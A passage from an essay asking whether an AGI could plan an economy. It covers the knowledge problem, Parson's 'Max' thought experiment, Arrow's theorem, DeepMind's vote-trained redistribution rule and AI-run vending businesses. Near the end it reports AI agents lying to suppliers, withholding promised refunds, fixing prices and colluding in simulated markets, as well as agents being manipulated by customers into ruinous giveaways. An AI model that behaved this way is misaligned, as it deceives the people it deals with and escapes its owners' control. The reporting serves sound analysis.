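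Planners don't have to abolish all markets, and Dapprich and Greenwood note that many socialist proposals keep something like a consumer market. Cockshott and Cottrell, for example, propose paying workers in labour certificates to spend on consumer goods, so that planners could see what sells. Planners would quickly learn from these sales that people liked the Walkman, but only after somebody had decided to make it. Dapprich and Greenwood also think that the Austrian case depends more on the state of technology than its defenders admit, and that planning processes might come to discover knowledge as markets do.

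### Could an AGI be an entrepreneur?

In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli tries to show that no AI could ever make that decision. He sorts agents by what they can do. A speed camera is merely active because it responds to a passing car in a preset way. A chess program is reactive because it chooses its own route to a goal it was given. An entrepreneur is proactive and sets new goals. Martinelli holds that only individual people can be proactive, because an AI system's goals always come from its developers, users or training data.

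It is unclear what counts as a new goal. Martinelli describes entrepreneurs as creating "proxy goals" to make a profit. For example, once an entrepreneur decides to buy copper from abroad, shipping traffic in the Suez Canal becomes relevant. But an AI system told to make a profit could also decide to import copper and start checking on the canal. Machines can therefore set new goals if proxy goals count as new, and if only the final goal counts, the human importer hasn't set a new one either, since both are after profit.

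Martinelli also argues that AGI is impossible in principle, because people can't model the complexity of the human mind. But engineers built self-driving cars without modelling a driver's brain, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games for itself, although a designer had set those goals beforehand.

A related objection is that machines have nothing at stake. Knowledge Problem quotes the economist Stephen Phelan, who thinks a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it "does not care" which outcome happens. Mises Wire's *AI Lacks the Entrepreneurial Intelligence to Plan an Economy* adds that a computer has no future of its own to improve, and that there may be no data on a new product.

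Human entrepreneurs also lack data on new products, which is partly why so many of their businesses fail. A market can discipline an AI trader even if it feels nothing about losing money. If the system trades with a fixed budget, it has less to trade with after a loss and more after a gain. Its owner can be the one with a stake in the result, as investors already are when they hire someone to manage their money.

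If an AGI could spot opportunities as well as Morita did, the Austrians could no longer say that discovery requires people. But a single AGI planner would still have a problem, because it would be the only judge of every new idea.

Suppose a good product looks so unpromising that anyone who considers it has a 70% chance of turning it down. With a single planner, it has a 30% chance of reaching the shops. If ten investors consider it independently and one acceptance is enough, its chance rises to 97%. With ten copies of one AI that all reason in the same way, its chance is still only 30%.

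Independent investors also back more bad ideas. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of accepting a particular bad idea, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A market can tolerate this because, as Cosmos Institute points out, an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital. The risk is greater with a planner, who could commit the whole country to a bad idea.

The Soviet computer industry is a real example of too few people judging new ideas. An article from the IMF (2025) contrasts Silicon Valley, where inventors moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once, with Zelenograd, its Soviet counterpart, where officials in Moscow controlled innovation. The Soviet Union had plenty of talented scientists. It differed from California in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove much by itself. But it suggests that more talent, which is mostly what an AGI would add, wouldn't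 have been enough.

A sensible planner might therefore fund rival AI teams and let them all continue, even when the planner thought a team was wrong. This would probably work better, but only because the planner no longer decided which teams could continue. If an AGI can act as an entrepreneur, the Austrian argument becomes a case for many competing AIs.

They would have to be different AIs, though. Acemoglu worries that a few companies will dominate AI and that much of humanity will get its information from the same model. A thousand firms advised by one model could all turn down the same Walkman. Acemoglu still wants decentralisation, but thinks it may require regulation in an age of AI, which Hayek's admirers may find hard to accept.

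### A planner surrounded by other AIs

A planner faces another difficulty because firms and households will have AI too. Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) grants that a modern computer might run a small economy from 1800. But it argues that firms and individuals in a modern economy use AI for their own decisions, so greater computing power makes the economy more complex as well as the planner more capable. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, add that the planner would have to model how the other AIs model one another, which they consider impossible.

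A planner with 1% of the world's computing power can't simulate the other 99% in detail. If every computer becomes ten times faster, the planner still has 1%. Waiting for AGI doesn't obviously help, because everyone else will presumably have it as well.

However, Marginal Revolution claims only that no AI could "perfectly" organise an economy, and markets aren't perfect either. In the comments, a reader called Alistair objected that planners don't need detailed models. One person can guess what another would like for lunch without being as clever, and weather forecasters don't track every molecule of air.

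But people, unlike air, change their behaviour in response to a forecast. Another reader, Sure, imagined factories that can make a part from either copper or silver. The planner's coarse model treats the metals as equivalent, so the planner expects half the factories to request each. But using copper leaves a little useful material over, so every factory's AI requests copper. The planner rations copper, and then they all request silver. Alistair answered that factories in a planned economy don't get to choose, because the planner sends them metal and tells them what to make. That would stop the switching, but the planner would still need accurate information about what each factory can do, and most of that information is in the factories.

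Sure's better objection was that the factories' AIs would together know more than the central one. Alistair agreed that this was a serious point and restated it as the claim that many decentralised AIs will always beat one central AI of equal strength.

Nobody has shown that one central AI will always do better than many separate ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which teams of AI agents often failed to do better than one strong agent. But those teams shared a task, so the results are little evidence about rival firms that know different things. Distance also favours local decisions. Trading firms put their computers close to the stock exchange to save milliseconds, and a rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

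The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that AI could predict an economy well enough to plan it. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes one of his examples, in which 160 teams of researchers used years of data and machine learning to predict how particular families would fare. Their models did only slightly better than chance. Sunstein blames a lack of data, so on his account the greater intelligence of an AGI wouldn't help much.

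But a housing planner needs to know only roughly how many families will move next year, not which ones. Totals are usually much easier to predict than what each person will do, and Sunstein accepts that AI might give accurate ranges of probability even for complex systems. Totals become hard to predict when people copy one another, as they do with a new fashion. Entrepreneurs can't predict fashions reliably either, which is another reason to prefer many small bets to one large one.

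### Deciding by machine and deciding from the centre

Machines can replace people without centralising decisions, and an organisation can centralise its decisions without replacing people:

| | One centre decides | Many decide separately |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide** | Walmart's managers at headquarters | Owners of independent cafés |
| **Machines decide** | Mrs. Fields's software | Trading programs on a stock exchange |

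Centralising decisions and automating them are separate changes. Walmart moved decisions from its stores to people at headquarters, while on stock exchanges, programs belonging to rival firms now make many of the trades. Even if a separate AGI ran each firm, an economy could still rely on prices and competition. The knowledge problem is therefore an objection to a single AGI planner, but gives little reason to doubt that AGIs could replace human managers. Anyone who thinks AGI will make central planning work also needs to explain why there should be only one planner.

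Markets made up of AI agents would have their own problems, such as collusion. Robson and Tosi cite research by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI trading programs tried to collude in simulated stock markets. If the AGIs that run canneries and tin mines colluded, the price of tin would no longer reliably reflect its scarcity. The machines could then behave rather like a single planner whose goals nobody had chosen.

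AI agents could also change what people pay for. Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute propose AI intermediaries that would bargain on behalf of large groups of consumers and pay suppliers for the benefit delivered, instead of for hours worked or subscriptions sold. Cosmos Institute objects that each intermediary would have to define "benefit" as something it could measure, and that most people would never inspect the definition. Competition would only partly help, because a patient would have to notice that an intermediary's idea of good health was wrong before switching to a better one.

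## Choosing the goal and getting people to follow the plan

Even if a planning machine could collect all the facts it needed and solve any equation at once, somebody would still have to give it a goal, and people in factories and shops would still have to carry out its plan. The law professor Edward Parson (2020) explored both problems in *Max* by imagining an AI of that name that runs an economy with unlimited computing power.

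### An economy run by Max

Parson makes computation free but keeps much of the economy as it is:

- Goods are still scarce, so shoppers have limited budgets and face prices.
- Many people still work, although perhaps far fewer than today.
- Consumers choose what to buy. Parson doesn't like being told what to consume, and Max also needs to see what people choose freely in order to learn what they want.
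- Firms still exist, and either people or separate AI systems manage them.

Data is not free, and Parson calls it the weakest link in the thought experiment.

Parson places Max in a middle range of technology, well beyond today's business software but "not requiring general or super-intelligent AI systems". This contradicts premise 2, that open-ended tasks need human-level general ability. But this is Parson's assumption, so its weight against premise 2 depends on what Max turns out to need.

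### Quotas and the manager who knows more

The simplest version, Quantity Max, works like Soviet central planning without the arithmetic errors. It tells every firm which inputs it will receive and how much to produce, and the quantities always match.

Parson thinks this version would fail because of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone with private information and different interests to act on your behalf. Max's agents are the managers, who can use any discretion they have to cut quality, skim off inputs, mistreat workers or pollute where Max can't see.

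In an invented example, each steel mill can make either 100 or 120 tonnes a day, depending on its furnace, and only its manager knows which. If Max sets every quota at 100, managers of the better mills can take it easy, but at 120, managers of the weaker mills will miss the quota or pass off brittle steel as sound. A manager who admits to 120 gets a harder job, so to get an honest answer Max would have to offer a bonus worth more to the manager than the easier job.

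A sensor on the furnace might change this, but a faster computer wouldn't, because the missing number isn't in the data. Parson accepts that closer control reduces the problem, but it also removes the reason for having managers. Abolishing firms and having every worker report directly to Max would leave each worker with a little discretion. If separate AI systems managed the firms, they might favour their own shareholders or disagree with Max about what is good for society.

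An AGI that did all the work itself would have no human managers to supervise. Greater ability could therefore remove this part of the problem, but only by bringing the AGI close to Replacement AI, where Parson's assumption that people still work no longer holds. The public would then face its own principal-agent problem, because the AGI acting as its agent would know far more about the economy than the public does.

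### Prices, and a tax on a sack of fertiliser

Price Max sets the price of everything firms buy and sell, and leaves them to decide how to produce. A mill manager who finds cheaper scrap metal makes a larger profit, so managers have a reason to cut costs and need less supervision. The firm has to keep enough of that profit to make the effort worthwhile. Lange's planners also set prices, but Parson points out that Lange would have ordered managers to minimise their average costs and then taxed away everything they gained by doing so.

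The difficulty is that Price Max has to work out what a market would have charged, which brings back Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. Parson thinks modern firms may already record enough data, but admits that this is open to dispute. Even complete success would mostly reproduce market prices, which he compares to the Borges character independently writing *Don Quixote*.

Parson therefore prefers Pigovian Max, which lets buyers and sellers find a price and then adds a tax or subsidy. The tax charges people for harm their transaction does to others, and the subsidy rewards them for benefits to others. Both are called Pigovian, after the economist Arthur Pigou.

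Suppose, using invented figures, that a factory can make a sack of fertiliser for $18, and a farmer expects it to add $30 to the value of the harvest. They agree on a price of $24. Some of the fertiliser washes into a river, where it costs a fishery $8, so Max adds an $8 tax. At the old price the farmer would pay $32 for a $30 benefit, so the factory has to charge less. If it drops its price to $20, the farmer pays $28 and each gains $2. The sale goes ahead, as it should, because the $30 benefit is larger than the full cost of $26.

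For another farmer, with richer soil, a sack adds only $23. Without the tax, the factory might sell it for $20, and the fishery would lose more than the factory and the farmer gained. With the tax, no price suits both sides, so the sale doesn't happen.

| | First farmer | Second farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the farmer | $30 | $23 |
| Cost to the factory | $18 | $18 |
| Damage to the fishery | $8 | $8 |
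| Net gain to everyone | $4 | −$3 |
| Sale without the tax | Yes | Yes |
| Sale with the tax | Yes | No |

Max needs only the $8 figure to get both sales right, without any information about the soil or the factory's costs. That figure still has to be estimated, and Parson concedes that present methods of estimating how people value environmental damage are crude, although he is confident that Max could improve on them.

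People can also game the tax. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people know that something depends on it. A factory that paid tax by the sack would start selling bigger sacks. Max could switch to taxing by the kilogram, but the factory would then look for another loophole. In a footnote, Parson assumes that Goodhart's law doesn't fundamentally spoil the market prices that Max starts from, which is a large assumption.

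Parson also suggests that Max could collect the government's revenue from whatever gain remains in each sale. In the first farmer's case, it could take $3 of the remaining $4 and the sale would still go ahead, whereas ordinary taxes prevent some worthwhile sales. To do this, though, Max has to know the factory's $18 and the farmer's $30, which each has reason to hide. A factory that cut its costs to $15 would also gain very little if Max took most of the saving. Parson would leave some reward for low-cost producers, but this would reduce tax revenue by the same amount.

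Pigovian Max replaces much less human judgement than the other versions. Farmers still decide what to plant and manufacturers still decide what to make, so Max is in effect an extremely thorough tax authority. Parson remarks that it looks more like a regulator than a substitute for the market. The version he finds most workable therefore only weakly supports the idea that a machine could take over distributing resources.

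### Four numbers for a whole society

If Max only corrects for pollution and monopoly, it might not need an overall objective function, the formula a planner tries to maximise. It needs one once it treats people differently, for example by charging poor buyers less.

Parson proposes adding up everyone's welfare, with the weights depending on four numbers. They set how much inequality matters, how much the future counts compared with the present, how strongly to avoid risk, and how much material consumption matters compared with things like a clean environment.

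Small changes to these numbers can make a large difference. Suppose a flood barrier would prevent $100 million of damage fifty years from now. The barrier is worth up to $61 million today if Max discounts the future at 1% a year, but less than $9 million at 5%. Or suppose a policy gives a poor family $5,000 at a cost of $10,000 to a rich one. Max should adopt it only if a dollar counts for more than twice as much to the poor family as to the rich one. These numbers can't be found by measuring rivers or furnaces. Parson wants people to set them democratically, perhaps through a legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens.

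Max also has to measure each person's welfare. Economists often assume that people are better off with whatever they choose, but Parson notes that people buy things that harm them and fail to save for retirement. He imagines a personal assistant, Mini-Max, that would ask people about their hopes and regrets and pass on to Max only the information the economy needs. His claim that Max needs no general intelligence looks weakest here. A narrow program can add $8 to the price of a sack of fertiliser, but distinguishing a person's considered wishes from a passing impulse takes a much broader understanding of life. Parson's thought experiment therefore counts against premise 2 more strongly for setting corrective taxes than for judging what is good for people.

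The formula would also attract lobbyists. Parson thinks anyone who could shift it even slightly might become richer than any technology founder. Limiting the public choice to four general numbers makes it hard to favour one company. But many technical steps lie between those numbers and the tax on a particular sack, and few voters would be watching them.

Parson also worries about what else people might ask Max to tax. Max could reasonably impose what Parson calls an "unhappy worker tax" on firms that make their workers miserable. But a well-meaning planner might then want to tax grumpy people or members of an unpopular religion.

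### What Arrow's theorem forbids

People will disagree about the four numbers, and about most other goals, so someone has to combine their views. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three projects:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Hospital | Flood barrier | Railway |
| Group B | Flood barrier | Railway | Hospital |
| Group C | Railway | Hospital | Flood barrier |

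Two of the three groups prefer the hospital to the barrier, two prefer the barrier to the railway, and two prefer the railway to the hospital, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. No set of scores can represent them, because the hospital would have to score higher than the barrier, the barrier higher than the railway, and the railway higher than the hospital. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that cycles like this are exactly what prevents a single reward score from representing a group's preferences.

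The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem, which *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) sets out formally, covers every method of turning people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It considers three conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works whatever rankings people have.
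- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers the hospital to the barrier, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of the hospital and the barrier depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of the railway.

Any method that meets all three has a dictator, one person whose preferences always prevail. An AGI couldn't find an exception, because an exception is mathematically impossible.

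The theorem still allows good decisions. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, and it causes no trouble if people's views line up along a scale, as they might for Parson's discount rate. If everyone has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that the theorem covers only deterministic rules, and explores rules that choose by lottery. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) is pessimistic about finding any shared human goal, but accepts that total welfare can rise without one.

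Arrow's theorem also leaves out how strongly people feel, because it uses only rankings. Parson's weighted sum avoids the theorem by measuring the size of each person's gains and losses, but someone then has to compare one person's gain with another's loss. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes another common way around the theorem, in which an option is discarded only if an alternative would make someone better off and no one worse off. This rules out nothing in the table above, because every project is some group's first choice.

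AI companies already combine conflicting preferences when they train chatbots. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to give each answer a score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) describes how this reduces everyone's preferences to one number per answer. Ranking the answers by score gives the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

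With three options, the Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three voters rank the hospital first, the barrier second and the railway third, while two rank the barrier first, the railway second and the hospital third. The barrier wins with 7 points, against 6 for the hospital and 2 for the railway. Without the railway, the hospital wins by three votes to two, so whoever draws up the list can change the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training formula a "hidden ballot box" because the people who write it are choosing a voting rule, whether or not they realise it.

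Voters may also have reasons to misreport what they want, just as the mill managers did. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that some issue-by-issue voting rules resist this kind of manipulation. A society could try setting each of Parson's four numbers by a separate vote, but that would ignore how the numbers interact.

Parliaments also have to combine conflicting preferences, and Arrow's theorem applies to them in the same way, so none of this is a reason to prefer human government to a machine.

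### When the target leaves something out

A goal that everyone accepts can still produce unwanted results. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Economist, a system that set taxes in a video game. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The system taxed their income and shared the revenue equally, with the goal of maximising total income multiplied by a measure of equality.

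It settled on tax rates above 50% at every level of income, and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that real voters would accept this. Low earners might still come out ahead once they received their equal share of the revenue, so the policy could score well on equality. But people also care about keeping what they earn, which the formula left out. The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another.

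CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a system that looks for the best use of a region's land. It might recommend lucrative crops over nutritious ones, which could leave people there hungrier. If powerful local people influence the data, its advice may also favour them.

A faster optimiser would only choose the lucrative crops sooner. General intelligence has a real advantage here, because an AGI might well realise that the farmers wanted to eat, while a narrow optimiser would not. Whether the AGI acted on this would depend on its own aims and on whether its owners let it depart from the formula they had written.

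### A redistribution rule that won votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes training an AI to win votes, which avoided the need to write a formula for fairness. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company DeepMind.

The experiment used an investment game for four people. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among them.

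Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins, while each poorer player puts in both of their 2 coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. Three familiar rules would divide it very differently:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

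Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, players can live off other people's contributions, so contributions fall over time. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to invest but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards effort relative to means, but the richer player here gets back half of the 5 coins they put in and may stop contributing.

Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. Another AI system then tested rules on these simulated players to find one that would win as many of their votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money.

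| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on simulated selfish players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The winning rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal games, it got 47.4% of the vote against the ordinary liberal egalitarian rule, which was too close to show which one players preferred.

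The human referees were 61 former players who had about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were not experts in public finance, so beating them is little evidence that an AI could outperform a treasury. The players also didn't know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred the human if they had known.

The system optimised correctly for the selfish simulated players it was trained on, but its rule failed with real people. The simulated players cared only about maximising their own returns, and the system learned to pay mostly the three poorer ones, who had most of the votes. When real people played, the richer ones quickly stopped contributing, which left even the poorer players worse off. Data on how real people behave fixed the problem, and a narrow program was enough to use it.

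### Whether a country is like the game

Some headlines treated the experiment as evidence that AI would govern better than people. In *AI Would Run the World Better Than Humans, Google Research Claims* (Mind Matters, 2022), the economist Gary Smith objected that governing a country is nothing like "a simple, rigged distribution game". Governments also build roads, enforce contracts and defend borders, and their policies change how much wealth there is to share. Smith cited the economist Arthur Okun, who compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket, because some of it is lost on the way. Smith also found it unsurprising that an AI trained on what people liked would choose something they liked.

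Smith is wrong that the game was only about dividing a fixed amount. The fund grew or shrank with what people contributed, and the rule trained on selfish players lost largely because it discouraged contributions, a small-scale example of Okun's leak. But his broader point is sound. A treasury doesn't know in advance that public investment will return 60%, and its citizens disagree about what counts as a return.

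Koster and colleagues wrote that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'", and in their summary for DeepMind they called the work a proof of concept in a simple game. They also acknowledged that a system trained to win majority support could sacrifice the interests of minorities.

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the word "democratic". They argue that democracy also needs leadership, organised groups that speak for different interests, and public debate. People may change their minds during a debate, but a system that adds up votes takes their preferences as given. A player who loses coins in the game can vote against the rule but cannot try to persuade the others that it is unfair.

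Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, largely accepted this criticism three years later, agreeing that training an AI on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy". They hoped that language models might help people to deliberate. They also reported a newer method, HCMD-zero, which doesn't need researchers to design rival rules. People vote between two games played under a random rule, simulated players are trained on the results, and the process repeats with an improved rule. After about seven rounds, the method's rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

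HCMD-zero doesn't rely on researchers' ideas about which rules are good, but researchers still choose who votes and how to count the votes. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will train the system may try to steer it. For example, a rich player might refuse to contribute during training in order to teach the AI that taxing the rich doesn't work.

### An AI that inherits the aims of its economy

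A planner's goal may also come from the economy that builds it, without anyone explicitly choosing it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies competing for profit in an economy devoted to growth will build AI that pursues growth, even at the expense of people and the environment. The paper is written from the perspective of post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries.

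The argument is plausible as an account of incentives, since companies tend to build what customers and investors will pay for, but it is less convincing as a prediction of an AI's goals. O'Neill and colleagues infer the machine's aims rather quickly from the company's, though a profit-seeking company can train a model to be polite, cautious or thrifty. Still, if a government bought its planning system from such a company, the system would probably have good measures of sales and costs and poor measures of everything else. Parson similarly doubted that tools built for private profit would adapt easily to public purposes such as measuring welfare.

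O'Neill and colleagues would replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several basic needs at once within environmental limits, without pushing any one goal to an extreme. They would also set hard caps on resource use. An AI that has to provide enough food and housing within a cap has less reason to strip a forest than one that has to maximise output. But someone still has to decide how much is enough. If a cold winter makes it impossible to heat every home within the carbon cap, the planner has to leave some homes unheated or exceed the cap, and it again needs weights to decide which.

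They also suggest that AGI might remove the computing limits that have long been an argument against planning, and might understand people's needs better than present institutions do. Narrow programs have already removed much of the computing limit. AGI could add more by understanding needs, but even here O'Neill and colleagues would have the AI only propose options and let citizens decide by direct democracy.

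### How far a cleverer planner would help

More intelligence would help with the parts of these problems that depend on finding things out. A cleverer Max could spot brittle steel sooner, estimate the fishery's losses more accurately and predict when a tax will make people stop investing. Max's advantage over managers might not last, since they could use equally clever AI to hide what they were doing. Max could also design better contracts, but it would still have to pay people to reveal things they would rather keep to themselves.

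No amount of intelligence can establish how much a poor family's dollar should count, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that. An AGI could explain the consequences of each choice. It might even persuade people to agree, but then it would be influencing the goal it was supposed to serve. AGI alone is therefore not enough to run an economy well. It also needs a goal, and either people with good reasons to co-operate or machines that can do their work.

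Human governments have the same needs and often meet them badly. These difficulties don't refute Premise 3, which is only that an AGI could do as well as present people and institutions. But they mean an AGI planner would depend on many of the institutions it was meant to replace, including elections to settle its goals and auditors to check what its managers report.

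## How AI has performed when put in charge of money, stock and policy

Premise 2 of the threshold claim is that only a system with human-level general ability can do open-ended tasks. Premise 3 is that such a system could do them as well as today's people and institutions. People have been giving machines real responsibility for decades, first for power stations and more recently for a shop with staff, so there is a record to compare with both premises.

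### Dispatching electricity and matching kidneys

Every few minutes, a grid operator has to find the cheapest way to meet demand for electricity. Suppose a region needs 600 megawatts. Wind farms can supply 300 for almost nothing, a gas station can supply up to 400 at $40 per megawatt-hour, and an old oil station charges $120. The dispatch program uses all the wind and 300 megawatts of gas, and leaves the oil station idle. Real grids have hundreds of stations, some of which take hours to start, and an overloaded line may keep the cheapest power from reaching customers.

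MISO, the grid operator for much of the American Midwest, uses a computer program to schedule power stations, a job that separate utilities used to do. Carlson, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *MISO Unlocks Billions in Savings*, estimate that the change saved between $2.1 billion and $3.0 billion from 2007 to 2010. The estimate is MISO's own, and pooling the power stations would have saved some of that money even with a cruder program. People still decide how much spare capacity to hold in case a station breaks down, what owners may charge, and whose power to cut first in an emergency.

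Kidney exchanges also depend on a narrow program. Someone who wants to give a kidney to a relative often can't, because their blood or tissue types don't match, but two such donor-patient pairs can sometimes swap donors. Suppose pair 1 could swap with pair 2, pair 2 with pair 3, and pair 3 with pair 4. Matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives four transplants, but a co-ordinator who starts by matching 2 with 3 gets only two, because pairs 1 and 4 then have nobody to swap with. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm (2007), in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets*, showed that an optimiser could find the best set of swaps for a pool of 10,000 patients.

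In a kidney exchange, a patient-donor pair can sometimes swap with either of two other pairs, and each choice gives two transplants. Someone has to decide whether the younger patient or the one who has waited longer should get the kidney. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, note that committees had set such priorities ad hoc. They asked members of the public to compare imaginary patients and turned the answers into weights for the algorithm. The results depended on the order in which the weights ranked patients and hardly at all on their exact size.

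The kidney exchange program only proposes matches. *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019) found that most never lead to a transplant, for example because a final blood test rules it out. Doctors and patients then have to deal with the consequences of the failed match.

These programs show that a task can stop being open-ended. Once committees had written down the priorities for allocating kidneys, a program with no understanding of kidneys could do much of the work. This doesn't refute premise 2, because people did the open-ended part beforehand. But anyone who thinks a task needs AGI should explain why people couldn't break it up in the same way.

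### Taxes and fisheries in simulation

Setting taxes is harder to break into parts, because people work differently once they know the rates. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to allow for this with *The AI Economist*, a system that set taxes in a video game. They trained the simulated workers and the tax-setter together, so that each kept adapting to the other. The combined score for income and equality was 16% higher under the system's taxes than under a well-known tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

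*The AI Economist* also tested an AI-designed tax schedule on paid online participants. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on a combined score for equality and productivity, so its 16% lead in simulation didn't carry over to real people. It did do better than the formula on a measure that gave low earners extra weight.

Shared resources such as fisheries also pose the problem that what benefits each user can ruin the group. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) had simple learning agents gather apples that grew back faster where more were left. The agents first became good at gathering and stripped the orchard. Later they learned to drive one another off, which let the apples recover but could leave some agents with much less than others.

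Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models a similar problem in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and they empty it in the third. The best model kept its resource from running out less than 54% of the time. Most models failed to work out the long-term effect of their catches on the group, and did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

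Those models are more than two years old and their successors can do the arithmetic easily, so the 54% is mostly of historical interest. A narrow system has also done well with real people. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster and colleagues (2025) trained a network to lend from a shared pool to players who could pay back or keep the money. It lent more freely when the pool was full, temporarily cut off players who kept too much, and did better than the standard rules. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the network and that people could understand, and players preferred it.

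### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

Running a business is a more open-ended test than managing a lake with one kind of fish. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Backlund and Petersson (2025) of the AI safety start-up Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, finished with $2,218 on average, but its worst run ended with $476. The one person who tried it finished with $844.

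None of the steps is difficult, but the models sometimes failed over long runs. One wrongly concluded that its business had closed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report the charges to the FBI as theft. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) filled up, so more memory alone might not have prevented them.

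By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was making about $8,000 in a later version of the test. Andon Labs reported that the model had lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. In a variant with competing machines, it arranged to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It had become much better at that task, but it disregarded everything the instructions left out.

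In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic gave Claudius tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would have been too long for its context window. Staff could send it requests over the messaging service Slack. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the first phase lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

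Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of several companies. They had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs. One agent held a "Happy Hour" and sold a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue, and asked for guidance.

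The agent could evidently do the sum, but it didn't until somebody asked. Andon Labs attributes much of this behaviour to the models having been trained to be helpful chatbots rather than to run businesses. If so, they lacked a sense of what mattered in the job, which is part of judgement as defined here. A well-timed question could fix this, at least temporarily.

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a way to collect payment before ordering, along with reminders and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although Cash struggled to exert authority. The business became profitable with newer models and additional sites in New York and London. Anthropic changed both the models and the procedures, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the improvement.

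The profits also depended on customers behaving reasonably well. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another of these machines into giving away its entire stock, a loss that human shopkeepers rarely suffer when customers cheat them.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

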